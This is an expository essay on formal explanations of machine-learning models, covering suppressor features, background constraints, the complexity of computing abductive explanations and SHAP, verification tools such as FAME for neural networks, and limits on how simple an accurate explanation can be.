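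The objection therefore holds for anyone asking about the function, but many people who use these methods are asking about the data instead. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 58.8 percent of respondents gave understanding patterns in data as a goal of their explanations, making it one of the two most common goals.

Some questions about a model's function also depend on its data. Suppose a hiring test understates the ability of one group by 5 points, and a model adds 5 points for members of that group. An auditor who looks only at the function will find that group membership affects the score, and may want to remove that effect. The model would then underrate everyone in the group. To tell this correction from discrimination, the auditor has to know how the test scores arose.

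### Inputs that can't occur

Logic-based explanations describe only the function, so they credit suppressors for the same reason that gradients do. In the first example, the only abductive explanation for the input (2, 1) contains both features, because a large enough change to either one reverses the prediction. A feature's inclusion in the explanation does not show that it is related to the target.

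But the data matter to these explanations in another way. They also cover inputs that no person could have, such as a husband who has never married. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, add background knowledge in the form of a constraint $\varphi$ that every possible input satisfies. A set of features $S$ is then sufficient if

$$\forall x:\; x_S = v_S \,\wedge\, \varphi(x) \;\rightarrow\; \kappa(x) = \kappa(v).$$

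A contrastive explanation likewise has to lead to an input that satisfies $\varphi$.

One of their small examples can be restated as a loan rule. A bank approves anyone who has at least two of three things: a steady job, savings and a guarantor. An applicant with a job and savings but no guarantor gets the loan. Over all eight combinations, the only abductive explanation is {job, savings}. Losing either would have led to a refusal, so {job} and {savings} are the contrastive explanations.

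Now suppose that the bank accepts a form without a guarantor only from people who have both a job and savings. Five combinations remain: her own and the four with a guarantor. Each of her three answers is now an abductive explanation by itself. Having no guarantor ensures approval, because only people with a job and savings can apply without one. The only combination still refused is a guarantor with no job and no savings, so the only contrastive explanation contains all three features.

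It would be strange to tell the applicant "We approved you because you have no guarantor", since under the bank's rule a guarantor can only help. The statement is true of everyone who can apply, but it depends as much on who applies as on the rule.

SHAP faces the same choice when it averages over the features it hasn't fixed. If the five possible forms are equally common, her scores are:

| Version of SHAP | Job | Savings | No guarantor |
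|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | +0.23 | +0.23 | −0.27 |
| Conditional | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.07 |

The marginal version runs the model on forms that nobody could submit, such as one listing a job but no savings and no guarantor, but it correctly shows that lacking a guarantor counts against her under the rule. The conditional version uses only forms that occur. Among those, each of her answers alone guarantees approval, so all three get equal credit.

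The marginal version is better for questions about the function, as it was for the loan form with the unused income tax field. According to Wilming and colleagues, Janzing and others argued for marginal expectations in 2020. But the marginal version has a weakness when the model is a trained network instead of a written rule. Training does little to ensure sensible outputs for inputs that never occur, and those outputs still affect the scores.

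Neither conditional SHAP nor constraints remove suppressors. Conditional SHAP still assigns them importance in both of the examples from Haufe and colleagues. In the second example, even someone who knows the constraint that $x_1 + x_2$ is always 1 or −1 needs both features to work out which value it takes.

### Where the constraints come from

In practice, somebody has to supply the constraints. Yu and colleagues automatically extracted rules from 62 versions of 24 public data sets, keeping only those with no exceptions in the training data. One rule was that every husband is married. On new data, the average rule was right about 99 percent of the time.

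The rules made abductive explanations much shorter. For decision lists (chains of if-then statements) trained on a data set about people's incomes, the rules cut the average size of the smallest explanation from 7.5 features to 3.7. The smallest contrastive explanation grew from 1.0 to 1.6 features, because many of the changes that had reversed a prediction produced combinations of features that no person could have.

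The rules also make LIME and SHAP look better by logical standards. Yu and colleagues took the features whose scores supported a prediction and checked whether they were sufficient for it. For decision lists, SHAP passed this test 49 percent of the time without the rules and 92 percent with them. LIME rose from 6 to 31 percent. Many of the counterexamples were therefore inputs that the rules exclude. However, most of the explanations that passed contained more features than necessary.

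When an explanation uses constraints, its guarantee depends on the underlying rules being true. A rule that held for every past borrower may fail for the next one, and then the explanation may fail too. Yu and colleagues reduce this risk by listing the rules each explanation relied on, so that a person can check them. But checking them requires knowledge of borrowers, which inspecting the model doesn't provide.

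### Defining the problem before the method

Haufe and colleagues blame much of the confusion on the order in which researchers work. Someone designs an algorithm, shows that it gives plausible results on a few data sets, and leaves open what question it answers. They propose six steps instead:

1. Find out what users and other affected people need to know.
2. Turn those needs into formal requirements and well-defined problems.
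3. Design methods that solve these problems.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the methods meet the requirements.
5. Test them on data for which the right explanation is known.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

The second step is the hardest to check, and Haufe and colleagues suggest relying on agreement among people from different disciplines. The two coins show that even a careful definition can easily leave out something that matters.

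Moshkovitz and colleagues made a similar appeal in 2026. They want researchers to put less effort into new methods and give priority to defining explanations, the properties these should have, and ways to evaluate and act on them. They don't ask anyone to stop developing methods, and they exempt research on model internals that aims mainly at scientific understanding.

They also consider the reply that deep learning succeeded with methods first and theory later, so explainability might do the same. They answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, since anyone could see predictions improve, whereas explainability has none. This is a good answer, although many researchers think they have such a signal. By the language model's count, 56 percent of the papers in the survey claimed to test whether explanations were faithful to the model. A common test is to remove a feature and measure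 how much the model's predictions worsen, and the suppressor in the first example passes this test. A developer can rely on that result to decide which inputs to keep, but a doctor can't rely on it to find the causes of a disease.

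## Do formal explanations reach models of practical size?

A well-defined explanation is useful only if someone can compute it. Researchers have used solvers to explain boosted trees and small neural networks, and have written compact proofs about transformers with a single attention head. Current language models, however, have billions of weights. Whether formal methods can ever explain models that large depends partly on how much computation each kind of explanation requires.

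### Which explanations are hard to compute

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking such a group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one significantly faster than by trying every group.

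Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard several explanation problems are for models with yes-or-no features:

| Problem | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that a set of features is sufficient | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | fast | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
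| Find the fewest changes that alter the prediction | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Count the inputs that get a "yes" with some features fixed | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

NP-complete problems are NP-hard problems whose solutions are quick to check. A coNP-complete problem is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Complexity theorists believe that $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are harder than either, and counting problems (#P) harder still.

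The difficulty of finding an abductive explanation depends on the sufficiency check in the first row, because the deletion algorithm runs that check once per feature. For a tree, we ignore the branches that contradict the fixed features and see whether all the remaining leaves give the same answer. For a linear classifier, we set every free feature to the value that counts most against the prediction and see whether the prediction stays the same.

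Networks have no such shortcut in general, because they can encode any logical formula. The unit $\max(0,\, 1 - a - b - c)$ outputs 1 if $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all 0, which violates the condition "a or b or c," and 0 otherwise. A network can have one such unit for each condition in a formula and answer "yes" if they all output 0 and "no" otherwise. If it answers "no" to some input, the empty set of features is sufficient for that answer exactly when the formula has no solution. A fast sufficiency check for networks would therefore also quickly determine whether a formula has a solution.

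For linear classifiers, finding the smallest explanation takes little more time than sorting a list. Suppose an applicant clears the threshold by 10 points, and letting each of her five answers vary could lower her score by at most 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 points. The three smallest losses add up to 9, so those three answers can vary together without changing the decision, and the other two are the smallest explanation. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) extends this method to models that decline to decide when the score falls in a middle band. An explanation of why a model declined must keep the score within the band, and the paper's formulation of this problem is NP-hard. Yet on ten data sets, its program was faster than an earlier method that solves an easier problem and doesn't guarantee the smallest explanation. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and practical cases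 may be much easier.

Exact SHAP scores are at least as hard to compute as the counts in the last row. If a classifier outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no," and all inputs are equally likely, the scores for a prediction add up to its output minus the average output, so one can use them to calculate how many inputs get a "yes." Exact SHAP is therefore hard for linear classifiers as well as for networks, although it is easy for a linear model that outputs the score itself. It is also fast for a decision tree with independent features, because one can calculate each leaf's contribution separately and add up the results. So which model is easier to explain depends on the kind of explanation.

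### Explanations that allow exceptions

Finding an explanation for a single prediction gets harder when the explanation only has to hold with a certain probability. The deletion algorithm works because a sufficient set stays sufficient when more features are fixed, but fixing more features can lower a probability. If all eight combinations of features in the loan classifier are equally common, it refuses 75 percent of applicants without a guarantor, but only 50 percent of those who also have a job. Adding the fact that the refused applicant has a job therefore weakens the explanation.

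*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that this problem disappears when we explain the model as a whole. Suppose we keep some of each applicant's answers, redraw the rest at random, and measure how often the decision stays the same, averaged over all applicants. Keeping only the answer about a guarantor gives 81 percent, and keeping the answer about a job as well gives 87.5 percent. Bassan and colleagues prove that this average never falls when we keep more answers. If the probabilities come from a fixed data set, we can therefore quickly find a set of features that meets a chosen level but would fall below it if any feature were removed. This holds for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network. For a single prediction of a neural network or a tree ensemble, the same task is NP-hard even with a fixed data set.

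This result helps an auditor who wants to know which features matter in general, but not an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her. It holds only for the recorded data.

Circuits are no easier to certify. To prove that the trivial circuit that always outputs "no" matches the formula network on every input, we would again have to prove that the formula has no solution. Researchers who look for circuits in language models avoid this difficulty by testing on a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves its guarantees, but only over limited regions of inputs.

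### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, many researchers assumed more than that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. It held that every algorithm needs time of at least $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports, is roughly

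$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered.

Many lower bounds on running times assumed the hypothesis and have now lost their support, including the bound that finding the largest group of mutual friends among $n$ people takes exponential time. Any claim that an explanation problem takes exponential time now needs another argument if it relied on the hypothesis. The NP-hardness results stand, because they only relate problems to one another. The comparisons that Barceló and colleagues draw between types of model depend on other standard assumptions, such as P ≠ NP, which is still an open question and would mean that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

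The new algorithm will not speed up the solvers that compute explanations either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the stated running time tries every assignment for any formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that the algorithm will never beat conflict-driven clause learning, a standard method for solving such formulas in practice.

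### The largest networks with guaranteed explanations

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the search by freeing many pixels of an image at once. Checking pixels separately and then freeing all those that pass would be unsound. In an OR gate with both inputs on, for example, either input can vary by itself without changing the output, but not both together. FAME therefore calculates a linear bound on how much the network's output could change, and frees as many pixels as the bound allows, much as in the linear classifier. Because the bound is conservative, some pixels that could safely vary stay in the explanation. If the network is small enough, an exact program, VeriX+, can then remove them.

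| Network | VeriX+ alone, features kept | Seconds | FAME then VeriX+, features kept | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 14 | 224 | 14 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 57 | 114 | 34 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56 | 333 | 9 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185 | 322 | 138 |

These networks are tiny, and the first has two hidden layers of ten units each. Boumazouza and colleagues describe their explanations as consistently smaller, but the third explanation grew.

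The largest network tested in the FAME paper is a ResNet, an image classifier with connections that skip layers. It sorts the 32 × 32 colour images of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes and, judging by the size of its layers, has a little over 100,000 weights. Exact methods consistently ran out of time or memory on it. FAME's first pass removed only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels from the explanation. Repeated passes, each with tighter bounds, removed 476 on average and took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. The paper also reports an average of 241 for the complete procedure and doesn't explain the difference, so the average explanation contains either about 550 or about 780 pixels.

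To get this far, Boumazouza and colleagues gave up the ability to show that every pixel in the explanation is needed. They also weakened the guarantee, which covers only changes of up to 2 steps out of 255 in the colours of the other pixels, whereas an abductive explanation in the original sense lets the other features take any value. With a FAME explanation, barely visible changes outside the chosen pixels therefore can't alter the class, but painting over the other pixels still could.

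Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, keep the full guarantee but work with smaller networks of three to eight layers, each with 3 to 16 units. To test whether a feature can be dropped from the explanation, they first pass the range of possible inputs through the network to get a range for each output. If these ranges show that the prediction cannot change, they drop the feature without calling a solver.

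These ranges are often too wide. Let $x_1$ lie between 0 and 0.7 and $x_2$ between 0.2 and 0.5. One ReLU unit receives $x_1 + x_2$, which is at most 1.2, and another receives $x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 0.5. Adding the two limits gives 1.7, but the true maximum of the units' sum is 1.4, because the first unit reaches its limit only when $x_2$ is 0.5 and the second only when $x_2$ is 0.2. When the ranges alone can't give an answer, Gomes and colleagues use them to simplify the problem for the solver.

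Here are their total times for explaining 20 images of handwritten digits:

| Network | Solver alone (seconds) | With bound propagation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 8 units | 1,456 | 2,444 |
| 4 layers of 10 units | 5,268 | 2,900 |
| 6 layers of 8 units | 9,171 | 2,513 |

Adding two units per layer multiplied the time by 3.6 with the solver alone, but hardly increased it with bound propagation. Bound propagation cut the time by 89 percent in the best case, a network for a set of smaller digit images, but was slower on 8 of the 14 networks tested, mostly the smaller ones. Although the trend is encouraging, the largest network in the table has only a little over 8,000 weights. Llama-3-70B, the language model in the experiments on beliefs, has more than half a million times as many weights as the ResNet.

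### How far proofs, theories and experiments reach

Compact proofs have so far covered even simpler networks, trained on tasks such as finding the largest of four numbers or modular addition. ARC does not require its heuristic estimates to be proofs, but it still has no adequate estimate for a trained network with 432 parameters.

Theories of learning apply to much larger models because they predict less detail. The theory that explains why the months form a circle matches the representations inside large language models, and the theory of scaling predicts how fast the loss of small transformers falls. Neither predicts the output for a particular prompt. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that networks can in principle be analyzed exactly, because mathematics and code specify them completely. In practice, theory can predict little about them because they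 are large, have many layers of nonlinear functions and are trained on messy data. The regularities researchers find usually hold only in closely related settings.

A larger model needs more compute for each run, but sampling doesn't need more runs. The 3,000 tests without a failure that put a failure rate below 0.1 percent are enough for a language model too. Testing one idea about its internals by activation patching takes three runs per pair of prompts. Searching for the right component to patch takes many more. Patching each of 5,000 components on 100 pairs of prompts takes half a million runs, and patching every combination of two components takes more than a billion.

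Researchers therefore take shortcuts. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the interventions with a regression on the activations. Whether this takes less computation depends on how many locations in the model the researcher includes. Another shortcut is to test only algorithms the researcher wrote down in advance. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that this can't discover an algorithm nobody has thought of.

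### Must a simpler explanation be wrong somewhere?

Even with unlimited computing power, there would be a limit to how simple a complete explanation could be. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function $g$ that stands in for the model $f$. The measure of complexity is $K$, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. Rao proves that if

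$$K(g) < K(f) - c$$

for a certain constant $c$, then $g(x) \neq f(x)$ for at least one input $x$. The proof takes only a few lines. If the two functions agreed everywhere, the short program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $f$ could not be as complex as we assumed.

The networks trained to find the largest of four numbers are an example. The function "output the largest number" is far simpler than the networks, which on average give a different answer on 0.08 percent of sequences, or about 13,000 of nearly 17 million.

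One objection is that a small error may not matter. The theorem guarantees only one disagreement, which could be on an input that nobody will submit. Rao's own results support this objection, because a local explanation can be much simpler than a global one and still be accurate in the region that matters. Suppose we approximate a smooth function by dividing each feature's range into ten steps and recording one value per cell. With 20 features, covering the whole input space takes $10^{20}$ values, while covering a neighbourhood one step wide in every direction takes one.

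Rao also argues that random functions can't be explained simply. If a function gives random yes-or-no answers to $2^n$ inputs, any explanation up to about 18 percent as long as the full table of answers is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao states the theorem for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, but this can't be right, since an explanation that records all but a hundred of the answers is wrong on at most a hundred inputs. The accuracy lost by simplifying therefore depends on how much structure the function has, and trained networks have a good deal.

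Whether a small error is acceptable depends on where the inputs come from. A bank forecasting its approval rate can accept a rule that is wrong for one applicant in a thousand. The same rule is risky if fraudsters can search for the exceptions, or if the exceptions are common among the customers of a new branch.

The theorem also applies only to explanations that replace the whole model. A statement such as "The model refuses every applicant who has neither savings nor a guarantor" can be exactly true of a very complicated model, because it doesn't cover the other applicants. Abductive explanations and accuracy bounds are statements of this kind, and the difficulty with them is finding a proof.

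### Can AI find the proofs?

AI systems have recently become very good at finding proofs. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The system solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it received, and none of the results brings us closer to resolving P versus NP, but human experts had failed to solve these problems.

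AI systems could help a great deal with compact proofs. Gross and colleagues devised their proof strategies themselves, and their bounds depended heavily on how they handled approximation errors. An AI system could try many thousands of strategies on each network, and a proof checker could reject any invalid proofs.

However, a better search doesn't shorten the shortest proof. Computational Complexity notes that P = NP would make it possible to find the proof of any theorem efficiently, provided that the formal proof is not too long. Some proofs about networks are probably very long. If every true claim that a set of features is sufficient had a short proof, then every formula without a solution would have a short proof that it has none, which most complexity theorists doubt. These are worst cases, and proofs about trained networks may be shorter. But where the weights have no structure,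 as Gross and colleagues suspect of many approximation errors, there may be no short proof for an AI system to find.

Someone also has to state the right theorem. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, warns that a proof checker may verify a different theorem from the one people intended. This mistake is easy to make with networks. For example, a verified proof that tiny changes to some pixels can't alter a prediction doesn't show that those pixels are irrelevant.

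### Building models that are easier to verify

Developers could choose models that are easier to prove things about, rather than look for better proofs about existing ones. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) studies one such design, which uses a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs. We can examine each small network separately to find the most that its feature could lower the total, then free features in order of their possible losses, as for a linear classifier. But such a model can't represent a rule like XOR, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. Such dependence is common in language, where the meaning of a word changes with the words around it.

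Developers can also keep the usual design and change the training. FAME's largest network, for example, was trained to resist small changes to the image. Boumazouza and colleagues note that even with such training, the region in which a prediction is provably safe may span only a few pixels for harder tasks, such as classifying ImageNet photographs. This approach has worked for small images but is far from guaranteed to work for a large model.

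### What would change each side's mind

People who doubt that formal explanations will scale should reconsider if someone proved a useful bound on how often a language model with billions of weights breaks a precisely stated rule, especially if the bound covered failures too rare for sampling to detect. A much earlier sign would be a calculation that matches sampling on ARC's 432-parameter network. They should also reconsider if a model designed for verification were about as good at writing and reasoning as an ordinary one.

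The case for formal explanations would weaken if AI systems that can settle famous conjectures repeatedly failed, even with large budgets, to prove anything useful about trained networks only slightly larger than those tested so far. A theorem that typical trained networks, not just worst-case ones, have no short proofs of their accuracy would be stronger evidence against formal explanations.

A practical, fast algorithm for NP-complete problems would also make sufficiency checks fast, which would make it feasible to compute abductive explanations for much larger networks. A proof that P ≠ NP would change little, because most researchers already assume it.
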